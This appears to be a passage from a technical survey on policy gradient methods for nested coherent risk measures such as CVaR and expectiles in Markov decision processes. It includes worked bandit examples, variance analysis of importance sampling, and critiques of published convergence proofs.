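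The good state is at the threshold, so $\lambda=2.98$ and only the bad state contributes to $h$. This gives $h=0.9\cdot2\cdot0.8=1.44$ for the risky action and 0.36 for the safe one. Raising $\theta$ moves probability from the safe to the risky action, so each visit to the start contributes $1.44-0.36=1.08$ to the gradient, before discounting. The system is at the start every second step, so the gradient is $1.08/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.68$. Solving for the value directly gives $V(\text{start})=0.9\,(0.4+1.2\,\theta)/0.19$, whose slope in $\theta$ is also about 5.68.

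The gradient needs the multiplier $\lambda$, unlike the constant that one can subtract from a state's Q-values in the ordinary policy gradient without changing the result. With the weights held fixed, a shift towards the risky action raises the total reweighted probability above 1, and the term with $\lambda$ corrects for this. Without that term, each visit to the start would contribute 3.56 instead of 1.08.

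Tamar and colleagues also write the gradient of a one-step CVaR as a conditional expectation, given that the cost $Z$ exceeds its quantile $q_\alpha$:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log P_\theta(\omega)\,(Z-q_\alpha)\,\big|\,Z>q_\alpha\big].$$

They state that this version also holds for discrete costs, but it divides by the probability of exceeding the quantile, whereas the general theorem divides by $\alpha$. These divisors are equal for continuous distributions. In the example, the probability is 0.35 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the conditional version would give a gradient of 8.12. In a one-step problem the error changes only the gradient's length, but over several steps it can differ from state to state and change the gradient's direction too.

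The second-order semideviation shows what happens when the constraints depend on the probabilities. For a one-step cost $Z$, with $\mathrm{SD}$ for the semideviation itself, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathbb E[Z]+\frac{\kappa}{\mathrm{SD}(Z)}\,\mathbb E\Big[(Z-\mathbb EZ)_+\big(\nabla\log P_\theta(\omega)\,(Z-\mathbb EZ)-\nabla\mathbb E[Z]\big)\Big].$$

The last term, $-\nabla\mathbb E[Z]$, appears because changing the policy also changes the mean from which deviations are measured. If a risk measure has no such formula, Tamar and colleagues draw a sample, solve the maximisation over weights on that sample as a convex program, and insert the resulting weights and multipliers into the theorem. They prove that this estimate converges to the true gradient as the sample grows.

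### Transitions that the agent cannot sample

Tamar and colleagues estimate the nested gradient by sampling in two phases. They first generate trajectories from the reweighted transitions. Then, for every state and action on a trajectory, they draw several next states from the real transitions and average over them to estimate $h$. If the value function is exact, the estimate converges to the true gradient as the number of samples grows. If it is approximate, the remaining error is at most proportional to the error in the values.

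The first phase requires a simulator, where a program can draw many next states from the current state, compute their weights and continue from one chosen with probability proportional to its weight. An agent in the real system cannot choose its next state. In the machine example, the machine breaks in half of all runs under the reweighted transitions, but the real machine breaks in a tenth of them. Luo and Delage note that the gradient also requires reweighted transitions when the action randomness is outside the risk measure, so the same problem arises there.

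The standard remedy is importance sampling. The agent collects trajectories from the real system and multiplies the contribution of step $t$ by the factor by which reweighting changes the probability of the path so far:

$$\xi_{s_0}(s_1)\,\xi_{s_1}(s_2)\cdots\xi_{s_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

The average is correct, but each factor can be as large as $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.25$, ten steps allow a weight of $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$.

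Such weights make the estimate useless in practice. Suppose that at each of ten steps the system enters a worse state with probability 0.25. CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ gives the worse state a weight of 4 and all others a weight of 0. The product of the ten weights is then about a million for roughly one trajectory in a million and zero for the rest. It has the correct mean of 1, but its variance is over a million. The chance that a batch of 200 trajectories contains at least one with a positive weight is about 1 in 5,000. Almost every batch therefore gives zero for the tenth step's contribution, and a very rare one gives an enormous value.

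The problem is well known from off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy generated. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the variance of a product of such ratios can grow exponentially with its length. This growth can be hard to notice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports variance estimates from 100,000 simulated episodes, in which the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32. The true variance is larger for 64 steps, but the trajectories that produce most of it were too rare to appear in the sample.

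Under nested CVaR, the policy's own randomness contributes to the explosion of the weights. A step with only one possible next state has weight 1, so the weights don't grow when both the policy and the environment are deterministic. But an untrained policy that picks actions at random makes almost every step random, and if this randomness counts as risk, the weights compound even in a deterministic environment.

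### Weighting states instead of trajectories

The gradient depends on the past only through the current state. It is therefore enough to know how much more often the reweighted system visits each state, whatever path led there. Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the discounted share of time that the real system spends in state $s$, and $d_\theta^\xi(s)$ the same share under the reweighted transitions. With the ratio $w(s)=d^\xi_\theta(s)/d_\theta(s)$, the gradient becomes an average over states that the agent really visits:

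$$\nabla V_\theta(s_0)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\theta}\Big[w(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)\,h(s,a)\Big].$$

Liu and colleagues introduced this kind of correction for policy evaluation and illustrated it with states arranged in a circle. One policy moves clockwise and the other counterclockwise, with the same fixed probability. Their trajectories differ greatly, and the trajectory weights have exponentially large variance. But by symmetry both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so the ratio is 1 everywhere.

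The three-state example behaves similarly. Reweighting doubles the visits to the bad state, so its ratio is 2, and the ratio of the good state is 0.46. The ratio of the start state is 1, because the system returns there every second step with or without reweighting. The policy makes a choice only at the start, so the gradient needs no correction. The trajectory weights, by contrast, have a variance of about 73 after ten passes through the start.

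Huang and colleagues adapted the method to nested risk. Their theorem characterises $w$ by a balance condition that involves only real transitions. For every function $f$ of the state,

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\theta}\big[w(s)f(s)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,f(s_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\theta,\;s'\sim P_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[w(s)\,\xi_s(s')\,f(s')\big].$$

The left side is the average of $f$ over the reweighted visits. The right side splits these visits into the start of the trajectory and arrivals from another state. (Huang and colleagues print an average over all visited states where the start state should be, as it is in the original theorem of Liu and colleagues.) In a small problem, setting $f$ to 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere gives one linear equation per state. In a large problem, one searches for the $w$ that minimizes the worst violation of the condition over a rich class of functions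 $f$.

The resulting actor-critic algorithm alternates between learning values (the critic) and improving the policy (the actor). Each round has five steps.

1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Use the critic's current values to find the worst-case weights $\xi$ and multipliers $\lambda$ in every state.
3. Solve the balance condition for the ratios $w$.
4. Compute $h$ for the recorded states and actions.
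5. Move the parameters against the sum of $w(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,h(s,a)$ over the recorded pairs.

The correction helps when many paths lead to the same states, but much less when the agent can reach an important state only through a long run of bad transitions. A state that the system enters only after ten bad transitions in a row, each with probability 0.25, has a ratio of about a million at $\alpha=0.25$, the same as the trajectory weight. Reweighting cannot make up for missing data on states the agent hardly ever visits, which is also why Du and colleagues' lower bound on regret grows exponentially with the horizon. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) adds that even knowing the ratio exactly does not always lower the variance.

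### Convergence to a stationary point

Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes the gradient small on average. Let $\varepsilon_w$ and $\varepsilon_h$ be the root-mean-square errors in the estimates of $w$ and $h$. After $K$ rounds, and up to constant factors,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E\,\|\nabla V_{\theta_k}\|^2\;\le\;\frac{B}{\sqrt K}+LG\Big(\varepsilon_w C_{\max}+\varepsilon_h\sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\varepsilon_w^2}\Big),$$

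where $B$ does not depend on $K$. The first term disappears with more rounds, but the second remains unless the estimates of $w$ and $h$ become accurate. The theorem thus requires a good critic and does not show that the algorithm will learn one. It also says nothing about how far the resulting policy is from the optimal one.

The other constants come from the assumptions:

- $G$ bounds how fast the action probabilities change with the parameters.
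- $C_{\max}$ bounds the values and $h$. For CVaR it grows like $1/\alpha$, so convergence is slower at stricter levels.
- $\sigma_w^2$, the average of $w^2$ over the real visits, must be finite.
- The nested risk must be smooth. Its gradient has to be at most $L$ and must not change abruptly when the parameters change a little.

The proof has a repairable gap. It bounds the error of the gradient estimate by the errors in $w$ and $h$ alone and ignores the noise from sampling a limited number of states. This noise adds a term proportional to $\sigma_w^2/\sqrt K$, which also vanishes in the limit. But if the reweighted system often visits states that the real one rarely reaches, $\sigma_w^2$ is very large, and the number of rounds needed grows with its square.

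The smoothness assumption is more serious, because CVaR violates it even in tiny problems. In the three-state example, the nested risk rises with slope 5.68 until $\theta=0.5$. At that point the bad state fills the entire worst half of outcomes, and for larger $\theta$ the risk is constant. At this kink, the threshold $\lambda$ jumps from the value of the good state to that of the bad one. Any threshold between these values also belongs to a saddle point, and the formula gives any number from 0 to 5.68 depending on which threshold we insert. Tamar and colleagues state their theorem for every saddle point, but the gradient does not exist at the kink.

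Huang and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR is not smooth in general. They show that smoothness follows if the worst-case weights and the multipliers have bounded derivatives with respect to the policy parameters, and if the constraints have bounded second derivatives. In a finite MDP with CVaR, the multiplier is the value of some next state and jumps whenever the quantile moves to a different state, so the condition usually fails at some policies. An algorithm will seldom reach exactly such a policy, and the gradient formula is correct almost everywhere else. But the convergence proof requires small steps to cause small changes in the gradient, which may not hold near these policies.

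### The Cliffwalk experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested their gradient only on a one-step choice between three assets. Huang and colleagues say theirs is the first experiment, to their knowledge, to optimise a nested coherent risk by policy gradient in an MDP. It uses Cliffwalk, a standard grid of 4 by 12 cells with the start and goal at opposite ends of the bottom row. The cells between them form a cliff, so the shortest path around it runs along its edge. Every move costs 1 and entering the cliff costs 100. In a second version, the agent slides into the cliff from the cells above it with a fixed probability, which Huang and colleagues do not report.

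The experiments compared nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ with the expected cost ($\alpha=1$). Each round used 200 trajectories of at most 500 steps, and the costs were not discounted, although the theorem on the ratios requires $\gamma<1$.

| | Deterministic grid | Slippery grid |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$ | Shortest path | Shortest path, often fails to reach the goal |
| $\alpha=0.25$ | Longer path | Longer path, along the top row |
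| Importance sampling | Diverged | Diverged |

On the slippery grid, the policy for $\alpha=0.25$ settled on a single path within 5,000 rounds. The detour along the top takes 17 moves instead of 13, which is a small penalty compared with a fall. Importance sampling worked only when Huang and colleagues shrank the grid to 2 by 4 cells. This fits the arithmetic above, since even the shortest path on the full grid takes 13 moves.

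On the deterministic grid, the algorithm failed to find the optimal policy. Without slippery cells, a policy that follows the edge never falls, so the shortest path is optimal at every $\alpha$, but the algorithm learned the detour. Huang and colleagues call this result interesting but do not explain it.

They observed on the slippery grid that the worst-case weight on walking from the start straight into the cliff was high early in training, which suggests a possible cause. A policy that picks each of the four directions equally often takes this step with probability 0.25, and CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ can raise that to 1. Because the policy's own randomness counts as risk, the edge is dangerous for an untrained policy on the deterministic grid too. The algorithm may have learned to avoid the edge while its moves were still erratic and never returned once they became reliable. The experiment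 does not test this explanation.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the state ratios contribute. It compares them only with trajectory weights, which are known to fail, and not with the simplest alternative, using no correction ($w=1$). The policy in this experiment is a table with separate parameters for each state, so the ratio multiplies each state's part of the gradient by a single non-negative number. Leaving it out changes how fast the policy improves in each state but never reverses the direction. The ratios matter more when states share parameters, because a change that helps in one state may then do harm in another, and the ratios determine which state takes priority.

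Recent algorithms take this shortcut or a similar one. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), which trains trading strategies that offset financial losses, holds the critic fixed while it updates the policy. Its policy update therefore omits the $\nabla V_\theta(s')$ terms in the recursion above, which arise because the values depend on the policy. These terms are the reason for following the reweighted transitions. Because few transitions exceed the threshold at strict risk levels, the algorithm also enlarges the policy's batch by a factor of $1/\alpha$.

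The method by Coache and colleagues learns value-at-risk and CVaR together. It uses the learned value-at-risk in place of the exact multiplier and derives the weights from it. Luo and Delage suggest that errors in these estimates may explain the method's poor results in their tests. Their surrogate gradient keeps the action randomness outside the risk measure and does not use reweighted transitions.

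## Why can policy gradient stop at a policy that is not optimal?

Under nested risk, policy gradient can stop at a suboptimal policy even if the gradient is exact and there is only one decision. This happens when the policy's randomness counts as risk. Slightly increasing the probability of a better action can then raise the risk or leave it unchanged, so gradient descent does not move towards that action. The convergence theorem of the previous section does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small.

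### Gradient domination for the expected cost

A function $f$ of the policy is gradient dominated if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$f(\pi)-\min f\;\le\;c\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\pi-\bar\pi)^\top\nabla f(\pi).$$

The maximum on the right is the largest decrease that the gradient predicts for a move to another policy $\bar\pi$. At a stationary point this maximum is zero, so the left side is zero too and the policy is optimal, even if the function is not convex.

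With a single decision, the expected cost has this property because it is linear in the action probabilities. Moving probability to a cheaper action always lowers it. For many steps, the argument starts from an identity known as the performance difference lemma,

$$V^\pi(s_0)-V^*(s_0)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_*(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi^*(a|s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $d_*(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends in state $s$. The gradient contains the same Q-values but weights them by the current policy's visits: its component for $\pi(a|s)$ is $d_\pi(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$. The best improvement available in a state is never negative, so replacing $d_*$ by $d_\pi$ costs at most a factor of $\max_s d_*(s)/d_\pi(s)$. This proves gradient domination with that ratio as the constant $c$, a result in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019).

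This ratio, called the coverage factor, is finite only if the current policy reaches every state that the optimal policy visits. A random starting state ensures this. If the start is uniform over $S$ states, every policy spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)/S$ of its time in each state, so the factor is at most $S/(1-\gamma)$. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) discusses such factors in more detail.

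*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives a two-state example that shows why the conditions matter. Each step has a cost of 1 for staying in the left state, 0 for staying in the right state, and 2 for moving between them. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total cost from the left state is 10 for staying there forever and 2 for moving right at once and staying there. Suppose the policy must choose "right" with the same probability $\theta$ in both states. Its cost from the left state is then $10+19\theta-27\theta^2$, which rises to 13.3 at $\theta\approx0.35$ before it falls to 2 at $\theta=1$. Gradient descent that starts below $\theta\approx0.35$ therefore ends at $\theta=0$.

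Separate probabilities for the two states remove this barrier, because the policy can first learn to stay on the right once it is there. But a learner that always starts on the left and never moves doesn't visit the right state, so it also needs random starting states for its gradient to include this improvement.

Bhandari and Russo prove that, under some regularity conditions, there are no suboptimal stationary points if two conditions hold. First, the class of policies is closed under policy improvement, so a step of policy iteration never leaves the class. Second, the one-step problem that policy iteration solves has no suboptimal stationary points. The shared $\theta$ violates the first condition. Nested risk can violate the second, even when the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state.

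Many practical policy gradient algorithms weight the visited states in the wrong proportions. For the expected cost, *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that tabular policy gradient converges to the optimal value despite this bias. The failures below can occur with only one state, so correct state weights do not prevent them.

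### A plateau where the gradient is zero

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 costs 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while arm 2 always costs 0.5. The policy plays arm 1 with probability $\theta$. (The examples leave out the discount factor, which would multiply every risk by the same number.)

At $\alpha=0.1$, the optimal policy always plays arm 2 and has a CVaR of 0.5. A cost of 1 occurs with probability $0.8\theta$. While this probability is below 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes also includes costs of 0.5, and the CVaR is $0.5+4\theta$. At $\theta=0.125$, costs of 1 make up the whole worst tenth. For larger $\theta$, the CVaR stays at 1 and the gradient is zero. Policy gradient therefore leaves a policy that plays each arm half the time unchanged, although its CVaR is twice the optimum.

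The plateau is wider at stricter risk levels (smaller $\alpha$). For $\alpha$ up to 0.8 it begins at $\theta=1.25\alpha$, so it covers 37.5% of the possible values of $\theta$ at $\alpha=0.5$ and 87.5% at $\alpha=0.1$. Every policy on the plateau is stationary, so a method that starts there stays at its starting value. Huang and colleagues instead describe two stationary points, at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$, and write that the starting value determines which one the method reaches. More samples don't help on the plateau, because each term of the gradient estimate is multiplied by the cost's excess over the threshold. The threshold there is 1 and no cost exceeds it, so every term is zero.

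Expected-cost problems can also have very small gradients, for example in a long chain of states with a reward only at the far end. That is a coverage problem, because the policy rarely reaches the reward. In the bandit, the gradient is exactly zero even when the policy keeps trying both arms.

A plateau can occur even in a deterministic environment. Suppose a short route always costs 13 and a long route always costs 17. A policy that chooses randomly between them has a CVaR of 17 as long as it takes the long route with probability at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.25$, the gradient is therefore zero unless the policy already takes the short route more than 75% of the time.

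These are the lengths of the edge path and the top-row detour in the Cliffwalk grid, so a plateau could explain why the algorithm of Huang and colleagues kept to the detour on the deterministic grid. Once the policy mostly takes the detour, the gradient does not push it back toward the edge path, even if the critic is accurate and the gradient is noise-free.

### A false minimum

Descent can also lead away from the optimum. Let arm A always cost 0.5, and let arm B cost 1 with probability 0.09 and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha=0.2$ the CVaR is 0.50 for A and $0.09/0.2=0.45$ for B, so B is optimal. If the policy plays B with probability $x$, its CVaR is

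$$\rho(x)=\begin{cases}0.5+0.225\,x & \text{if } x\le 0.879,\\ 2.5-2.05\,x & \text{if } x\ge0.879.\end{cases}$$

As the policy plays B more often, the risk rises to about 0.70 at 88% and then drops steeply to 0.45. If gradient descent starts below 88%, it ends at A, where the risk is 11% higher than necessary.

The hill exists because the worst fifth of outcomes initially contains only costs of 1 and 0.5. Moving probability from A to B adds some costs of 1 and many more costs of 0, but the costs of 0 stay outside the worst fifth as long as there are enough costs of 0.5 to fill it. They therefore start to lower the risk only when A has become rare.

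The threshold $t$ in the formula for CVaR also explains this. At a policy that always plays A, the best threshold is 0.5. The gradient evaluates B at the same threshold, which gives $0.5+5\cdot0.09\cdot0.5=0.725$, and the difference from A's 0.5 is the slope of 0.225. B's own best threshold is 0, which gives a risk of 0.45. Policy gradient thus evaluates a new action at the threshold that is best for the old one. Policy iteration computes the risk of each action at that action's own best threshold, so it compares 0.50 with 0.45 and switches to B in one step.

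Such failures occur because the one-step problem now has suboptimal stationary points, which violates one of Bhandari and Russo's two conditions. Huang and colleagues correctly remark that the other condition, closure under policy improvement, cannot explain the failures, because it holds when the policy can choose any $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

The loss at a false minimum can be much larger than 11%. Suppose arm C costs 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, arm D always costs 0.06, and $\alpha=0.1$. The CVaR is 0.5 for C and 0.06 for D, so always playing C has more than eight times the optimal risk. But switching from that policy to one that plays D a small share of the time raises the risk. C's threshold is 0, so every cost counts at the full rate $1/\alpha$, and the gradient depends on the difference between the arms' expected costs, which are 0.05 for C and 0.06 for D.

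Only a narrow range of starting policies leads to this failure, because descent reaches D from any policy that already plays it more than 5.3% of the time. But the failure does occur when someone first trains a policy for the expected cost and then uses gradient descent on the CVaR to make it safer, since the first stage ends at C and the second never leaves it.

### Why randomising between actions raises CVaR

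CVaR is concave in the mixing probability. If the policy plays B with probability $x$ and A otherwise, then

$$\rho(x)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1-x}\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(A-t)_+\big]+\frac x\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(B-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For every fixed $t$ the expression in braces is linear in $x$, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. So $\rho$ is lowest at one of its ends, which agrees with the result of Çavuş and Ruszczyński that deterministic policies suffice for CVaR. But a concave function can also rise from both ends towards the middle, and then the higher end is a local minimum but not a global one. The same concavity that makes randomisation unnecessary in the optimal policy can therefore keep a method that has to pass through randomised policies from reaching that policy.

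This is consistent with the convexity axiom, which is about holding half of each gamble, whereas a policy picks one or the other. Bearing half of A's cost and half of B's gives a CVaR of 0.475, the average of A's and B's CVaRs, but tossing a fair coin to decide which cost to bear in full gives 0.61. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) makes the same point with the variance, which falls when two losses are combined in a portfolio but rises when a die roll selects one of them.

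Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, describe the toss as an additional risk factor. If the risk were convex in the action probabilities, a one-state problem would have no local minimum that isn't global. But they prove that, under a mild continuity condition, the expectation is the only convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the cost and is also convex in these probabilities.

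*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives a simple example of a coherent measure that is not concave in the mixing probability. The measure is the larger of CVaR at level 0.5 and a weighted average that puts 0.8 on the mean and 0.2 on CVaR at level 0.1. A cost of 5 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 1.4 with probability 0.5 both have a risk of 1.4, but a fair coin toss between them has a risk of 1.2. The first has a high weighted average and the second has a high CVaR at level 0.5, while the mixture is moderate on both. For such a measure, as for the semideviation in the organ-transplant example, the best policy may randomise.

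### Expectiles have no such trap

A mixture's expectile always lies between the expectiles of its parts. As in the Q-learning rule for expectiles, the expectile of a cost $X$ is the point $y$ at which the following function is zero:

$$G_X(y)=\tau\,\mathbb E\big[(X-y)_+\big]-(1-\tau)\,\mathbb E\big[(y-X)_+\big].$$

It falls as $y$ rises. For a mixture of A and B, $G$ is simply the weighted average $(1-x)\,G_A+x\,G_B$. Below the smaller of the two expectiles both terms are positive, and above the larger one both are negative, so the average must cross zero in between. If B has the lower expectile, a larger share of B pulls the average down and moves the crossing point to the left. The risk therefore falls all the way from A to B:

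| Share of B | CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | Expectile, $\tau=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.613 | 0.495 |
| 88% | 0.696 | 0.483 |
| 95% | 0.553 | 0.477 |
| 100% | 0.450 | 0.471 |

The slope cannot reach zero before the optimum either, however many actions there are. Let $y$ be the current expectile, $y^*$ the expectile of the best action, and $\tau\ge1/2$. The best action's $G$ falls at a rate of at least $1-\tau$, so at $y$ it is at most $-(1-\tau)(y-y^*)$. The mixture's $G$ falls at a rate of at most $\tau$. Moving probability to the best action therefore lowers the expectile at a rate of at least $\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}(y-y^*)$. For one decision, this bound is gradient domination with the constant $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which is 9 at $\tau=0.9$.

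Expectiles are the only coherent measures that depend only on the distribution and have the betweenness property. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) studies a weak version of this property, which requires a mixture of two equally risky costs to be exactly as risky as each of them. Every elicitable measure has the weak version, because a value that minimises the expected loss for both costs also minimises it for their mixture. Ziegel showed that among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, only expectiles have even the weak version.

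For any other coherent measure of this kind, some pair of equally risky costs has a mixture that is riskier or safer than both. If the mixture is riskier, the risk peaks as the policy shifts probability from one action to the other, and lowering one cost slightly leaves a local minimum on the other side of the peak that is not optimal. If the mixture is safer, a policy that randomises between the two actions has lower risk than either action alone.

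Changing the objective can also prevent policy gradient from stopping at a suboptimal policy. Luo and Delage average over the policy's actions outside the risk measure, which makes the one-step risk linear again. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) notes that expected conditional risk measures have gradient domination.

### A bound on the gap

Huang and colleagues bound how far a policy can be from optimal in an MDP with many states. Their bound has the form of gradient domination with two extra terms:

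$$V_\theta(s_0)-V_*(s_0)\;\le\;D\,\Big(\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\pi_\theta-\bar\pi)^\top\nabla V_\theta(s_0)+\epsilon_L+\epsilon_U\Big).$$

At a stationary point the gradient term is zero, but the residuals $\epsilon_L$ and $\epsilon_U$ may remain.

The lemma is printed with $\bar\pi-\pi_\theta$ in the gradient term, which is the right sign for rewards but the wrong one for costs. The proof ends with the correct sign. With the expected cost, for example, a policy that always plays arm 1 in the first bandit has a cost of 0.8, although 0.5 is achievable. No change of policy can raise this cost, so the printed maximum is 0 and the bound would imply that the policy is optimal.

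The coverage factor $D$ is the largest ratio $n_*(s)/n_\theta(s)$ over all states. Here $n_\theta(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$ when the current policy runs under its reweighted transitions, and $n_*(s)$ is the discounted number of visits for the optimal policy under the same weights. The reweighted transition probabilities sum to 1 for the current policy, but they can sum to more than 1 for the optimal policy. If that sum is large enough at every step, $D$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

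The policy residual $\epsilon_L$ arises because the gradient uses the wrong threshold. A comparison with the optimal policy requires the optimal policy's thresholds $\lambda_{*,s}$, while the gradient contains the current ones, $\lambda_{\theta,s}$. Exchanging them costs at most

$$\epsilon_L=\gamma\sum_s n_\theta(s)\,\Big|\big(\lambda_{\theta,s}-\lambda_{*,s}\big)\Big(1-\sum_{s'}P_*(s'|s)\,\xi_{\theta,s}(s')\Big)\Big|,$$

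where $P_*$ contains the optimal policy's transition probabilities. (The definition in the paper weights states by shares of time instead of numbers of visits and so loses a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The paper's own worked example matches the version given here.) A state contributes nothing if the two thresholds agree, or if the current weights also give the optimal policy a total probability of 1. For the expected cost all weights are 1, so the residual is always zero.

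In the example with arms A and B, a policy that almost always plays A has a threshold of 0.5, while the optimal policy has a threshold of 0. The current weights give B's outcomes a total probability of $5\cdot0.09=0.45$, so the residual is $0.5\cdot0.55=0.275$. The actual gap is 0.05. Moving to B looks worse by 0.225 to first order, but the gradient term in the bound cannot be negative, so the bound overstates the gap.

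The constraint residual $\epsilon_U$ measures the error in the gradient's linear approximation of how the limits on the worst-case weights change with the policy. It includes the error from using the current policy's multipliers where the comparison requires the optimal ones. CVaR's limits, $0\le\xi\le1/\alpha$, do not depend on the policy, so $\epsilon_U=0$. The semideviation limits the average size of the deviations under the policy's own probabilities, so its limits change with the policy.

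Huang and colleagues write that $\epsilon_L$ for CVaR is proportional to $1/\alpha$. More precisely, its largest possible value grows this way, because the weights can be as large as $1/\alpha$. With arms C and D, the total reweighted probability reaches the full $1/\alpha=10$, which gives a residual of $0.06\cdot9=0.54$ and a gap of 0.44. On the plateau of the first bandit, the residual is 0.5 at every $\alpha$ below 0.8, although the plateau widens as $\alpha$ decreases.

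The bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are equal in some problems. Huang and colleagues prove this with a two-armed example in which $\alpha=0.5$. The first arm always costs 1, and the second costs 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The policy plays the first arm with probability 4/9, so its risk is 1, whereas always playing the second arm would give a risk of 0.2. They find a zero gradient and a residual of 0.8, before discounting.

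But at 4/9 the costs of 1 have a probability of exactly 0.5, so the policy is at a kink and any threshold between 0 and 1 is valid. With a threshold of 0, the gradient term is 0.8 and the residual is zero. The two sides are still equal, but the example no longer shows that the residual is needed. The paper's first bandit does show this. For every policy inside its plateau, the only valid threshold is 1, the gradient is zero, and the gap and the residual are both 0.5.

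### The rate of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent takes a step against the gradient and then moves to the nearest table of valid action probabilities. Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the nested risk is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the policy. With step size $1/\beta$, the best of the first $T$ policies satisfies

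$$\min_{t}V_{\theta_t}(s_0)-V_*(s_0)\;\le\;D\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{32\,S\,\beta}{(1-\gamma)\,T}}+\epsilon_L+\epsilon_U\right),$$

where $D$ is now the largest coverage factor along the way, and $\epsilon_L$ and $\epsilon_U$ bound the residuals for all policies. The first term halves when the number of steps quadruples. The residuals do not shrink with more steps. For the expected cost they are zero, and the bound becomes the known guarantee of convergence to the optimum.

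Huang and colleagues print this result with $D$ multiplying only the square root. Their proof applies the earlier bound, in which $D$ multiplies all three terms, and then drops $D$ from the residuals without justification. The version above follows from their argument. The difference matters when the optimal policy spends much of its time in states that the current policy rarely visits, because $D$ is then large.

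The smoothness assumption usually fails for CVaR, but only kinks that bend upwards are a problem. Where the graph bends downwards, as at the top of the hill between A and B, a step lowers the risk by at least as much as the gradient predicts, so the descent argument still works. Upward kinks can occur where two next states swap places in the ranking by value, and a fixed step size may then carry the policy back and forth across the lowest point.

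### How common are bad stationary points?

The tightness theorem establishes that the bound holds with equality for at least one MDP and policy. It doesn't establish that every problem with nested risk has a bad stationary point, or that the typical loss is large. The abstract of the paper by Huang and colleagues calls instances with large gaps "abundant and easy to construct". The bandits support "easy to construct", but supporting "abundant" would require knowing how often such gaps occur in some realistic class of problems, which the paper doesn't survey. Arms A and B also show that a large residual is not evidence of a large gap.

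The result depends largely on the starting policy, which often gives all actions the same probability. From there, descent gets stuck in the first bandit if $\alpha$ is below 0.4, ends at the wrong arm with A and B, and reaches the right one with C and D.

Huang and colleagues propose studying whether exploring with a combination of expected cost and coherent risk would help. In the first bandit, any positive weight on the expected cost restores a slope towards the better arm. With A and B, the false minimum disappears when the weight on the expected cost exceeds about 35%. With C and D, the combination fails at every weight, because C has the lower expected cost and a small share of D raises both parts of the objective.

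## When does policy gradient reach the global optimum?

Policy gradient reaches the global optimum under nested risk if the risk measure excludes the randomness in the policy's choice of actions and the learner visits every state. Under these conditions there are no suboptimal stationary points, just as for the expected cost. For CVaR and expectiles, the best policy under this objective is also the best one when the risk measure includes action randomness, so a learner can train on the easier objective and still reach the optimum.

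### Averaging over the policy's actions

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, define the value of a policy as follows (restated for costs):

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{s,a}(V^\pi).$$

The average over actions is taken outside the risk measure. The contraction argument for the risk-averse Bellman operator still applies, so the equation has exactly one solution. A policy that picks one action per state has no action randomness, so its value is the same whether such randomness is treated inside or outside the risk measure.

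In a problem with one decision, the objective becomes linear in the action probabilities. Arms A and B of the previous section have CVaRs of 0.50 and 0.45, so a policy that plays B with probability $x$ now has a risk of $0.5-0.05x$. The risk no longer rises between the arms, so gradient descent moves towards B from every starting policy. The plateau in the first bandit's objective also becomes a slope.

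With more than one decision, the value is no longer linear, because the values of the next states depend on the policy too. The machine example shows the difference between the two objectives in this case. Suppose that the policy maintains the machine with probability $m$ in the good state and runs it otherwise. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the nested CVaR from the good state is:

| Probability of maintaining | Action randomness inside | Action randomness outside |
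|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.03 | 31.03 |
| 5% | 31.70 | 30.30 |
| 11% | 32.54 | 29.37 |
| 50% | 24.49 | 22.45 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

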